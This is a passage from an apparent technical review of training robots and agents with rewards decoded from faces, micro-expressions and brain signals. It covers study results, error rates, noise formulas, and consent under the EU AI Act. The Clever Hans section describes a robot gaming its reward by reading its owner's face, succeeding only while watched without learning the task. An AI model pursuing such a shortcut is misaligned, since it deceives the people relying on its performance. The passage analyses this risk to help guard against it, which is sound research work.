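The network beat chance on sessions not used in training, from the same 17 people (p = 0.0024, meaning guessing would do this well about once in 400 tries). It still beat chance without the hand-made gesture labels, though less clearly (p = 0.0207). It tended to fail on the observers whom the human readers also found difficult, which suggests that some people show their reactions less.

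Ten new people then watched a bus that learned from their faces as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than a random policy would have. In seven, it ended up favouring a matching that ranks passengers highest, which leads to the best behaviour. Two of the six matchings do this, so a random guess would have been right about one time in three. In only three sessions did the bus end up confident that passengers ranked highest. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers had to recruit friends and run these sessions in their own homes, without payment or a practice drive, and they suspect that this made the results worse.

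The last test used the robot arm and the cans. Fourteen of the original observers each watched the arm make seven movements from a set of eight. For this task, Cui and colleagues reduced the network's output to a single score for how positive a face looked. They averaged the score over each whole movement, because people presumably react to an attempt to bin something and not to single arm commands. They then averaged over all observers. The resulting ranking agreed with the true rewards at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034). Averaging helps to compare complete attempts, but the robot can't learn from the average which part of an attempt was wrong, and a robot at home would have only one observer.

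No experiment tested new people on a new task. The live bus sessions used new people but kept the original task, and the arm test gave a new task to the original participants, who again earned money from each can.

### What the reaction mapping measures

The labels came from the game's designed reward, not from asking the observers how they felt about each event. Paying the observers was meant to make their hidden reward match the designed one. If an observer enjoyed a spectacular crash even though it cost her $5, her grin was still labeled −5 in the network's training data.

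The mapping therefore estimates which reward a paid student was probably looking at when making a similar face. The owner of the can robot gets no money when it recycles a can, and she may find its clumsiness endearing or not care much about recycling. The mapping will still produce a number for her face, and without a payout to compare it with, she can't easily tell that the number is wrong.

The network also receives no information about the task, which allows Cui and colleagues to transfer it from a bus to a robot arm. But a given facial expression must then mean the same thing in every task, much as in interaction-grounded learning.

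### When people know that the camera is on

Other systems get the meaning of a face from elsewhere, and researchers often ask people to make their faces easy to read. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) used the face to predict button presses. In a task inspired by prosthetic arms, the agent had to choose the right grip for each simulated object. The user had one button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the agent back to the start. The agent tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, and learned to predict from them how much punishment would follow each action.

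The agent that could see the user's face soon learned to keep changing its grip until the user's expression showed approval, and then move forward. With a new object in each of 15 rounds, it needed 137.4 button presses on average, against 623.6 for an agent that couldn't see the face. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of seeing the face, because the other agent knew each object only by a code number and couldn't apply what it had learned to the next one. When there were only two grips to choose from, the agent that couldn't see the face did better.

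All of these results came from a single well-trained user. The researchers had asked her to be as expressive as possible and to make simple, repeatable faces. The agent learned what her faces meant from her button presses, so if she had frowned for "yes", it would have learned that instead.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told half of the groups that their facial expressions would help train the agent, though only their key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared them with the friends or relatives training agents in the same room.

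The network predicted key presses from faces with 66% accuracy for visitors who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, compared with about 50% for guessing. The instruction raised accuracy to 70%, the leaderboard to 73%, and both together to 78%. Competition made the whole face more active, so it may have affected these visitors the way the poker chips affected the Robotaxi observers.

The researchers then trained new agents on the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the sign predicted from the face. In three of the four conditions, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they scored around 10 points, about half the score of agents trained with the correct signs. The program examined faces only when someone had pressed a key, so, like EMPATHIC, it did not have to detect whether an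 expression was a reaction to the agent.

A simpler approach is to fix the meanings in advance. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used an existing program to classify the expressions of a person watching a toy car in a maze. A happy face counted as +1, and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1. The car combined two estimates when it chose an action:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)\right]$$

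$\hat Q$ estimates the long-term value of an action under the maze's designed reward, and $\hat H$ predicts the person's feedback, as in TAMER. The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks at every step, so the person guides the car's early exploration and the designed reward takes over later. The shrinking weight limits the damage from misread faces, but the method requires a designed reward, which many users of human feedback lack.

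Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned well even though the classifier flipped the sign of the reward about 15% of the time. This figure includes only mistakes in naming the expression, not cases in which the person looked happy about something other than the car's last move. The demonstration was also informal, and the paper's numerical comparisons all used simulated observers.

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws sketches of things such as cats and crabs. In a pilot study with seven people, smiles went with higher ratings of a sketch and frowns with lower ones, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in magnitude. The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the 128 numbers that encode a drawing, and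 another learned to adjust those numbers so that the predicted expression improved.

The new model drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. A model trained to make people smile could have succeeded just by being funny, but Jaques and colleagues also asked 79 other people which of two sketches they preferred. These people chose the new model's sketches 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times (38%).

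| System | Did the researchers tell people to teach with their faces? | What gave the faces their meaning | What the faces trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | No, only that they were recording reactions for research | The known rewards of a game, with pay to match | A live agent, on faces alone |
| Veeriah and colleagues | Yes, one practised user | The same user's button | A live agent, together with the button |
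| *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* | In two of four conditions | Key presses at the same moment | Agents replaying recorded sessions |
| Arakawa and colleagues | Yes, according to Cui and colleagues | A fixed list of good and bad expressions | A live agent, together with a designed reward |
| Jaques and colleagues | Not stated | Ratings from a pilot study | A drawing model, from recorded faces |

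### Working out what a person reacted to

In Robotaxi, smiles were nearly useless as a signal, although they are the most obvious one to use. They made up a large part of all the gestures but didn't correlate strongly with gains or losses. Frowns and nods were more informative, and typically began about one and a half seconds after the event. An agent that treated every smile as +1 would have learned very little. Jaques and colleagues saw users smile at the idea of a computer drawing, or at their own faces in the webcam window, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. They also cite Hoque and Picard's finding that people tend to smile when they are frustrated. *Methodological Variations to Explore Conflicting Results in the Existing Literature* describes people smiling to hide bad feelings.

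The Robotaxi observers sat in a room with nothing to watch but the agent. At home, most of a person's facial expressions will be about something else. Suppose a robot's owner visibly reacts to one in ten of its successes and failures, and makes an unrelated expression once a minute. If the robot looks for expressions in the 3.6 seconds after each event, it will see a relevant one 10% of the time and an unrelated one about 6% of the time. More than a third of the expressions it learns from will then be unrelated to the robot. Cui and colleagues suggest adding gaze and gestures in future systems. Gaze could at least show whether the owner was looking at the robot.

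Even a genuine reaction does harm if the agent credits it to the wrong action. Arakawa and colleagues tested this with a simulated observer that approved whenever the agent moved closer to the goal of a maze. Adding this approval to the designed reward sped up learning when it arrived immediately, but not when it arrived up to two steps late. DQN-TAMER spread each piece of feedback over the last few steps and still outperformed the other methods, even though it assumed the wrong delay probabilities.

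People's faces also change as they get used to an agent. The more sketches Jaques and colleagues' users had seen, the more sadness and the less concentration their faces showed. The correlations were modest (0.25 and −0.16), but the researchers were training their model to reduce both expressions, so a late sketch would have scored worse than an early one on sadness and better on concentration, whatever its quality. The Robotaxi recordings contain little evidence about such changes because the bus never improved. An owner who has come to expect success may react only to failures, and a network trained on those recordings has no examples of this.

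The Robotaxi observers were also all between 18 and 28, and most came from one university department. Cui and colleagues expect a mapping to work better if it learns from the person who will use it, and warn that a shared mapping may fail for groups that are rare in the training data. The psychological evidence has a similar gap. Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) note in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* that all earlier studies in which people produced facial expressions for particular emotional scenarios came from Western cultures.

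Asking people to exaggerate reduces several of these problems, because a deliberate grimace is easier to see and the person can time it. But like pressing a button, making a deliberate expression again requires attention and effort, and people can do it strategically. Cui and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating busy hospital corridors, where someone who knows that it learns from faces could steer it to everyone else's detriment.

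### Do faces report feelings?

Much of this work assumes that a face shows what a person feels. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption in adults from different cultures, children, newborns and people born blind. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make the face without feeling the emotion. A scowl, for example, often communicates something other than an emotional state. Barrett and colleagues conclude that none of these expressions is reliable and specific enough, across people and situations, to diagnose a feeling.

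A facial signal that is better than chance can still mislead a learning agent, because the agent has to infer the outcome from the expression, and that inference depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the owner smiles at 40% of the robot's successes and at the 20% of its failures that are funny. If successes and failures are equally common, a smile means success two times out of three. Early in training, when the robot most needs guidance, it might fail four times out of five, and a smile then means success only one time in three, since $0.08/(0.08+0.16) = 1/3$. A rule that counted each smile as +1 would then reward more failures than successes.

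More recent work also finds a great deal of variation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People judged the emotions in the photographs differently when they could also read the scenario. Actors in a studio may not behave like people at home, but they had good reason to make their feelings clear. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists regret and envy among the emotions that seem to have no distinctive facial expression, and argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on what our ancestors gained or lost by displaying it.

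Other researchers see a closer connection. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* cites an experiment in which observers rated the faces of people watching amusing and sad films, and the ratings were associated with what the viewers said they were feeling at the time. *More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found 13 patterns of facial movement, each distinctive of one emotion or a pair. But five of the emotions, including admiration, had no distinctive pattern, and tenderness and triumph shared the same smile. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a third position, that individual facial movements result from a person's appraisals of an event and not from emotions such as anger or joy. This would suit reward learning well, since an appraisal of whether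 an event helps or hinders one's goals is close to a reward.

These positions disagree mainly about how much context one needs to read a face, and less about whether faces carry information. The evidence of variation is therefore strongest against a fixed list like the one in DQN-TAMER, which turns a named emotion into a reward regardless of the person or the task. EMPATHIC learns from data which movements go with which rewards, without naming emotions, so it could work even if no face had a universal meaning. It is weakest in a new setting, where the same movements may go with different rewards. Variation is least a problem for face valuing, because the user's button presses keep correcting how the system interprets her face. The can robot's owner could also press buttons during its first few days and again from time to time, but she would then be giving some of the deliberate feedback that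 reading her face was supposed to make unnecessary.

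## Micro-expressions and brain signals as rewards

People can exaggerate a frown or hold back a smile, so a robot that learns from ordinary expressions learns partly from what its owner chooses to show. Micro-expressions are involuntary, as are the error-related potentials that occur in the brain when a person sees a mistake, and people usually don't notice either. As feedback, these signals would require no effort from the owner and would be hard to fake. But they are faint and brief, and a program that detects one still has to work out whether the robot did something the owner didn't want.

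### How long micro-expressions last

Psychologists usually define a micro-expression as a brief facial movement that reveals an emotion the person is trying to hide. For years they disagreed about its maximum duration, proposing limits from a fifth of a second to half a second. To measure how long these expressions last, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *How Fast are the Leaked Facial Expressions*, asked 22 people to keep a neutral face while watching 17 video clips, some happy and others disgusting, frightening, sad or infuriating. Participants lost 5 yuan for each expression they let slip.

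Two coders then went through the recordings frame by frame. For each fast expression, they marked the *onset* (the first frame that differs from the resting face), the *apex* (the frame where the expression is most intense), and the *offset* (the last frame before the face returns to rest). The participants helped identify movements unrelated to emotion, such as pressing the lips together to swallow.

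The camera recorded more than 1,000 expressions, 109 of which lasted less than half a second. On average, these took 140 milliseconds to reach the apex and lasted 314 milliseconds in all. Only about a dozen were short enough to meet the fifth-of-a-second definition. Yan and colleagues proposed an upper limit of 500 milliseconds for the whole movement, or 260 for the part from onset to apex. The 500-millisecond limit is partly circular, because they had discarded longer expressions before fitting the curve they derived it from. Still, such short expressions would give a robot little data, since a camera running at 30 frames a second captures the average rise from onset to apex in about four frames.

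### How a program recognises one

A single frame of a micro-expression looks almost like a neutral face, so recognition programs compare frames. *SAC²-Net* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the onset with the apex in two ways. *Optical flow* estimates how far and in which direction each point on the face has moved. *Motion magnification* redraws the face with the movement exaggerated, here by a factor of five.

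Magnification sometimes distorts the face, and optical flow sometimes comes out nearly uniform, with no visible pattern of movement. Because the two methods often fail on different clips, the network estimates how reliable each one is in each region of the face and fills in the unreliable regions of one with information from the other. During training, the network also receives a verbal description of the muscle movements in each clip, such as eyebrows pulled down and inward. The network learns from these descriptions that clips with similar movements are related, even when their emotion labels differ.

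The accuracy of micro-expression recognition depends heavily on the test. In *CASME II*, Yan, Li and Wang built a standard collection by selecting 247 spontaneous micro-expressions from nearly 3,000 facial movements filmed in a laboratory. Their own program sorted these into five categories with 63% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' network reached 88% on the same collection and 83% on a similar one, SAMM, when tested on people it hadn't trained on. On DFME, a much larger collection with seven categories, the network's accuracy was 59% on one test set and 52% on another.

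All of these tests used training and test clips from the same collection. When the researchers tested the network on a third laboratory's clips, using only three categories (positive, negative and surprise), it scored 56% after training on CASME II and 52% after training on SAMM. Random guessing would score 33%. These were the best cross-dataset scores of the six methods that Zheng and colleagues compared. They are probably a better guide than the 88% to how a recogniser would work in somebody's home.

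Even these results are optimistic, because each test clip contains a micro-expression and comes with its onset and apex marked. *MEGC2025* (2025), which describes a recent competition, calls this unrealistic, and the competition requires programs to find the micro-expressions in long videos before classifying them. *Making the Invisible Visible* (2026) describes finding them, called *spotting*, as a critical bottleneck for practical use, because programs still produce false alarms and get the timing wrong when people behave naturally.

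### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter a great deal when the event is rare. As an illustration, suppose that the can robot's owner shows displeasure in 2% of the time windows that the robot examines. Its detector has 80% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 80% of the windows in which she shows displeasure, and 95% *specificity*, meaning that it correctly ignores 95% of the others. Out of 10,000 windows, 200 contain displeasure, and the detector flags 160 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. The share of alarms that are right is

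$$\frac{160}{160+490} \approx 0.25$$

If the robot treated every alarm as a reward of −1, about three out of four punishments would follow moments when the owner had shown no displeasure. With half-second windows, it would receive nearly six false punishments a minute. The specificity would have to rise to about 98.4% for half of the alarms to be right.

Waiting for a second signal can also make an alarm more likely to be right. If a second detector were just as good and made unrelated mistakes, an alarm from both at once would be right about 84% of the time. But two detectors that monitor the same face will probably share some mistakes, because a swallow or a shift of the eyes can set off both. The CASME II figures suggest that such movements are common, since micro-expressions made up only about one in twelve facial movements even in a laboratory arranged to produce them.

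### Do micro-expressions reveal hidden feelings?

Paul Ekman Group, the best-known promoter of micro-expressions, makes the strongest claims about them. Its company web page, *Micro Expressions*, states that they expose a person's true emotions, occur in everyone and can't be prevented. Yan and colleagues' experiment gives limited support to the idea that people show feelings they are trying to hide. Participants had a financial reason to keep their faces still, and brief expressions appeared anyway. But two of the 22 showed no expression during any of the clips, so some people apparently can prevent them. Roughly nine in ten of the expressions that did appear lasted too long to count as micro-expressions.

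A reward decoder also has to infer a hidden feeling from a facial movement. Porter and ten Brinke (2008), in *Reading Between the Lies*, noted that the widespread belief that micro-expressions reveal hidden feelings had received little empirical attention. They asked people to respond to emotional pictures with their real expression, a neutral face, or an expression of something they didn't feel, and examined 104,550 frames of video. According to Yan and colleagues, the experiment produced very few micro-expressions, most of them from people who were faking an expression or showing a genuine one, and only one from somebody keeping a neutral face. If micro-expressions also occur when people are hiding nothing, a robot can't conclude from one that its owner is concealing her displeasure.

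Zheng and colleagues point out that facial muscle movements don't correspond one-to-one with emotions. Anger and disgust, for example, both lower the brows. The doubts about reading feelings from ordinary faces therefore apply to micro-expressions too, and each brief clip contains less evidence to settle them.

No published system seems to have trained a policy on micro-expressions, though an obscure one may exist. Existing face-based systems, including Cui and colleagues' EMPATHIC, learn from ordinary expressions. It is unknown whether an agent could learn anything useful from micro-expressions alone.

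### From an electrode to a reward

Research on brain signals has progressed further, and several groups have used the signals to train agents. Most of this work uses *electroencephalography* (EEG), which records voltages through small metal discs on the scalp. An error-related potential appears as a brief dip in the voltage, which is easy to see in an average over many errors. In a single recording, the dip is mixed with the brain's other activity, so a classifier has to estimate whether it is there.

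*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to three simple computer games. Five people silently watched a program steer a cursor to a target, catch a falling egg and find its way through a maze on a grid of 100 squares. The program made one move every 1.5 seconds, and the system extracted 800 milliseconds of the EEG recording for each move. It averaged many of these segments into two templates, one of the typical response to correct moves and one of the typical response to wrong moves. A regression model then scored each new segment by comparing it with the templates, and the system counted the move as an error if the score passed a threshold.

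Xu and colleagues measured the decoder's accuracy with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen wrong move a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The decoder scored 0.77 for the cursor game, 0.83 for the egg game and 0.89 for the maze.

To train such a decoder, somebody has to label moves as right or wrong, which for the maze requires already knowing the solution. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on the egg game, where the right move is obvious, and used it on the maze. It scored 0.81, so most of its accuracy carried over. A decoder trained on the cursor game scored only 0.69.

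The simplest way to turn the decoder's output into a reward is to subtract a penalty whenever it detects an error. An agent that learned the maze this way needed about 2,070 judgements per training run, or 52 minutes of uninterrupted watching. The sessions lasted less than 15 minutes per game, so these results must rely largely on reused recordings, unless there were longer sessions that the paper doesn't describe.

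The method that Xu and colleagues recommend needs fewer judgements. People watch 10 or 20 runs through the maze before training begins, and the system uses their responses to estimate $Q_h(s,a)$, the value that the observer seems to place on each move. It assumes that she approves of a move with a probability that rises with this value:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_h(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_h(s,a')/\alpha\right)}$$

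Here $\alpha$ controls how sharply the probability depends on the value. Because the model deals in probabilities, one misread response shifts the estimate without settling it. The system then converts the estimated values into an extra reward for each move, $r_a$, and adds this to the game's own reward for winning, $r_e$. In training episode number $e$, the agent receives

$$r_e + 3e^{-e/80}\,r_a$$

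The $e$ raised to a power is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The weight on the brain signal starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 by episode 80, and is almost zero by episode 400.

With 20 runs watched in advance, this method used about 506 judgements per person, a quarter as many as the simple penalty. The agent learned the maze 2.25 times faster than one without a brain signal. The maze's own reward for winning was available throughout, so the agent could also have learned the task without a person.

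Shrinking the weight also makes sense because false alarms make up more of the decoder's reported errors as the agent improves. On average, the decoder correctly identified 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones, though the paper describes recruiting five people and lists maze accuracies for twelve. If half of an agent's moves are wrong, about 71% of the errors the decoder reports are real. Once only 5% of the moves are wrong, about 11% are real, so a signal that was useful early in training can later penalize mostly good moves.

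### Robot arms and replayed recordings

Two papers from 2025 extend the method to a simulated robot arm. The earlier one, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), gave the arm a task much like the can robot's. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The brain recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes.

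A small neural network called EEGNet estimated the probability $p$ that a two-second recording contained an error response. Kim and colleagues trained it on eleven of the twelve people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each person. Its accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, though for a few people it was barely better than guessing. They rewarded the arm with $1-p$ rather than converting the probability to a yes-or-no label. They combined this with a *sparse* designed reward, which the arm received only when it finished the task (a bonus) or hit something (a penalty).

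Late in training, the arm with the brain signal succeeded in 39% of its attempts, while the arm with the sparse reward alone succeeded in none. A third arm, which had a detailed designed reward that also scored how closely it followed an ideal path, succeeded in 54%. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* presents the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

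In the later paper, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings from the same dataset and examined how much weight the signal should get. They centred the reward on zero:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

$r_{\text{env}}$ is the sparse reward, and $\alpha$ now weights the brain signal. If the decoder assigns a 90% probability that an observer would have seen an error, the bracket is −0.4, and a weight of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.12. If the decoder rates an error as likely as not ($p = 0.5$), the signal adds nothing.

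| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, but a weight of 0.5 made the arm perform worse than it did without the brain signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that the larger weights amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious, which would also explain the few collisions in the last row. The success rates are rough estimates, because they varied by 0.32 to 0.45 around their averages, more than the difference between any two rows.

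In the earlier paper, however, the strongest of three weights (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7) worked best. The tasks and training times differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that a weight chosen for one experiment can be wrong for another. The researchers could pick a good weight because they could measure in the simulator how often the arm succeeded. Someone who uses brain signals because she can't score the task automatically would need another way to choose the weight.

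A more basic problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The 12 people had reacted to a different robot, and the researchers replayed their recorded brain signals while the arm learned. These recordings can guide the arm only if a program selects an error recording when the arm makes a mistake, which requires the program to have its own definition of a mistake. The later paper describes feeding recordings to the decoder in sequence but gives no rule for matching them to the arm's moves. Without such a rule, the brain reward would be unrelated to what the arm had just done, and something else would have to explain the improvement. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that a person's live reactions could train a robot.

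### Measuring blood flow instead

*Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG and localises activity more precisely, but blood flow changes slowly, so the signal lags events by five to seven seconds. An arm that received 40 commands a second would carry out 200 or more before the response arrived.

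*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brain signals contain information about an agent's performance. The study recorded signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the agent started each episode well and began to play badly at a random point. A classifier labelled the agent's behaviour as good or bad from a few seconds of signal at a time. Its average *F1 score* was 67%. This score is high only if most of the classifier's detections are correct and it finds most of the real cases. The score fell to 46% when the classifier had to distinguish three levels of performance.

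Signals varied a good deal from person to person. When the researchers took a classifier trained on other people and adjusted it with a small sample from the new person, it improved by 17% with two levels and by 41% with three. A robot's owner would therefore probably need a calibration session, during which somebody else has to decide which of the robot's moves are good.

This study didn't train any agents, but Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) trained them in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They used recordings of 21 people and a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. The recordings were again made in advance, but each was paired with the move the person was watching or making at the time. In this respect the experiment is closer to real feedback than one that replays reactions to another robot.

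The researchers tried three ways of using the decoder's output. They could add it to the reward, add it to the agent's estimate of the action value $Q(s,a)$, or use it to decide which past moves the agent should study more often. In each case, the adjusted quantity is

$$n_t = \beta\,\left(x_t + c_t\,\mu[\hat y_t]\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the original quantity, $\hat y_t$ is the decoder's verdict on the move, $c_t$ is its confidence, $\mu[\hat y_t]$ is the typical size of the quantity for moves with that verdict, and $\beta$ is an overall weight. For example, if good moves typically have a value of 4 and the decoder is 70% confident that a move was good, the method adds 2.8 to the estimated value before applying $\beta$.

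Adding the signal to the action values clearly sped up learning, using it to select moves for study helped a little, and adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The published learning curves use the best-performing value of $\beta$, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The signal helped most when the agent received it at the very start of training, and it didn't help at all once the agent succeeded in much more than 20% of its attempts.

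To check that the benefit came from the brain signal, Santaniello and colleagues flipped some of the decoder's outputs. The more they flipped, the smaller the advantage from the adjusted action values became, as expected if the outputs contained real information. However, the labels used to train the decoder came from nearly optimal policies. As with EMPATHIC, the participants didn't supply the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match what the participants thought of the robot.

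### Learning the cue instead of the task

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated and reported in 1907 that Hans usually gave the right answer when he could see his questioner and the questioner knew the answer, but failed otherwise. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. The questioners didn't know they were giving him the answers, and his owner believed he could count.

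Hans's owner rewarded correct answers, and Hans learned to produce them by watching people for a small movement, which was easier than arithmetic, though nobody had meant to teach him this. A robot that can see its owner while it learns could find the same shortcut. If it is being taught to recycle cans, it could move its gripper over the table until its owner's face relaxes, then pick up whatever is underneath. It would recycle cans perfectly while she watched, but it would not have learned to recognise them.

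The face-valuing agent, which kept changing its grip until the user looked pleased, was designed to do something very similar. According to Cui and colleagues, its choices depended only on the user's expression and not on the state of the task. That may be acceptable for a prosthetic hand, which always has its user nearby, but it would be useless for a robot that has to sort cans overnight with no user present.

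The decoder can also pick up the wrong cue. In Santaniello and colleagues' watching sessions, bad behaviour always came after good behaviour within an episode. If blood flow changed slowly during the episode, perhaps from boredom, that change would help a classifier separate bad from good even if the person had no opinion about the agent. The robot arm's worst behaviour also included abrupt, unnatural movements, so the classifier might be detecting a response to sudden motion rather than a judgement of performance. The published results don't show that either happened. An experiment could test for these effects by showing people an arm that moves jerkily but succeeds, or one that starts badly and then improves.

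Pfungst exposed the trick by removing the cue. A researcher could test the can robot the same way, by having it sort a table of new objects while its owner is out of the room.

### The case for and against involuntary signals

The best argument for using brain signals is that people can't give deliberate feedback quickly enough to keep up with a fast agent. Xu and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge every move in the maze by pressing one of two keys. With 1.5 seconds between moves, they correctly marked 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. With half a second, these figures fell to 56% and 22%, even though the researchers excluded anyone who responded to fewer than half of the moves. Participants also found the faster game less comfortable. The EEG decoder did better on wrong moves, at 73%, but it was tested on laboratory volunteers rather than anonymous online workers,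 so some of the gap may come from differences in effort.

Involuntary signals could also help people who can't easily press buttons, give voice commands or make facial expressions. They offer some protection against strategic feedback, because an error-related potential is much harder to produce on purpose than a smile.

The main argument against using these signals as rewards is that surprise and disapproval are different. Kim and colleagues used recordings from people watching a robot, and the robot's unexpected actions were also the wrong ones. At home, an unexpected action may be a good one. Suppose the can robot finds a quicker route to the bin, over the top of the cereal box. Its owner is startled and then delighted, but a decoder that responds to violated expectations reports an error, and the robot goes back to the slow route. Conversely, she may hardly react to a mistake she has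 come to expect.

In the maze, the decoder was also more accurate when the agent moved to a wrong square (77%) than when it wrongly stayed where it was (72%). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that some errors matter more to people, but a wrong move could equally be more noticeable than a missing one. If so, the robot would receive more punishment for acting wrongly than for failing to act, regardless of which its owner thinks is worse.

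A person who gives feedback with buttons knows what she pressed, can choose not to press anything, and can press the other button if she changes her mind. She has no such control over a reward decoded from her face or brain signals, because she can't perceive the signal. She doesn't know what number the robot received, so she can't tell when it is wrong. If she reacts to a phone call while the robot is lifting a can, she can't mark the reaction as irrelevant. She can withhold feedback only by taking off the headset or leaving the camera's view. A screen that showed her the decoded reward and let her change it would restore some control, but having to watch it would cancel out the effort saved by not using buttons.

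### Consent and the law

This lack of control complicates consent. The owner agrees to be measured when she agrees to wear a headset, but she can't know in advance which reactions it will pick up, and she may not be aware of them afterwards. A guest who walks past a camera used to detect micro-expressions hasn't agreed to be measured.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, and its recitals list satisfaction and amusement among the emotions. A robot that turned micro-expressions into estimates of pleasure and displeasure would fit this definition. An error-related potential is harder to classify, because noticing an error isn't clearly an emotion or an intention.

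Article 5 prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A factory therefore couldn't train its robots on irritation that its workers try to hide, even if they agreed. Outside those settings, the Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk, and Article 50 requires deployers to inform the people exposed to it. The Act doesn't count private users as deployers, so the can robot's owner wouldn't have to tell her guests under this article.

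Article 5 also prohibits subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", along with purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers what a system does to a person, so it doesn't apply to merely reading a signal that she doesn't notice. It might apply to a robot that learned to influence her through cues she doesn't notice, but only if the robot also met the conditions about her decisions and harm.

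## How noise and a wrong model of the person change the learned reward

Decoders that read faces and brain signals make many mistakes, and a learner can credit even a button press to the wrong action. The harm depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on their number. A robot can learn the right behaviour from a decoder that is wrong 40% of the time, yet learn the wrong behaviour from one that is wrong less than 30% of the time.

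### Errors that average out

Suppose every outcome of the can robot's actions is either good or bad. Let $r$ now be the hidden reward, +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one, and let $\tilde r$ be the decoded reward, also +1 or −1. The decoder labels a good outcome as bad with probability $a$ and a bad outcome as good with probability $b$.

After a good outcome, the decoded reward averages $(1-a) - a = 1 - 2a$. After a bad one, it averages $b - (1-b) = 2b - 1$. A single formula covers both cases:

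$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = (1-a-b)\,r + (b-a)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are the same for everything the robot does and add up to less than 1, the multiplier $(1-a-b)$ is positive, so good outcomes still earn more than bad ones on average. If $a$ and $b$ add up to exactly 1, the readings contain no information. If they add up to more than 1, bad outcomes earn more than good ones on average.

Errors of this kind mainly slow the robot down. With $a = b = 0.3$, readings of good and bad outcomes average +0.4 and −0.4 instead of +1 and −1. The number of readings the robot needs to tell them apart grows roughly as $1/(1-a-b)^2$, so it needs about six times as many.

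### A constant that changes when to stop

The decoder adds the second part of the formula, the constant $(b-a)$, to every outcome. The constant makes no difference in a task of fixed length, because it contributes the same total to every plan, but it can matter a great deal when the robot influences how long an episode lasts.

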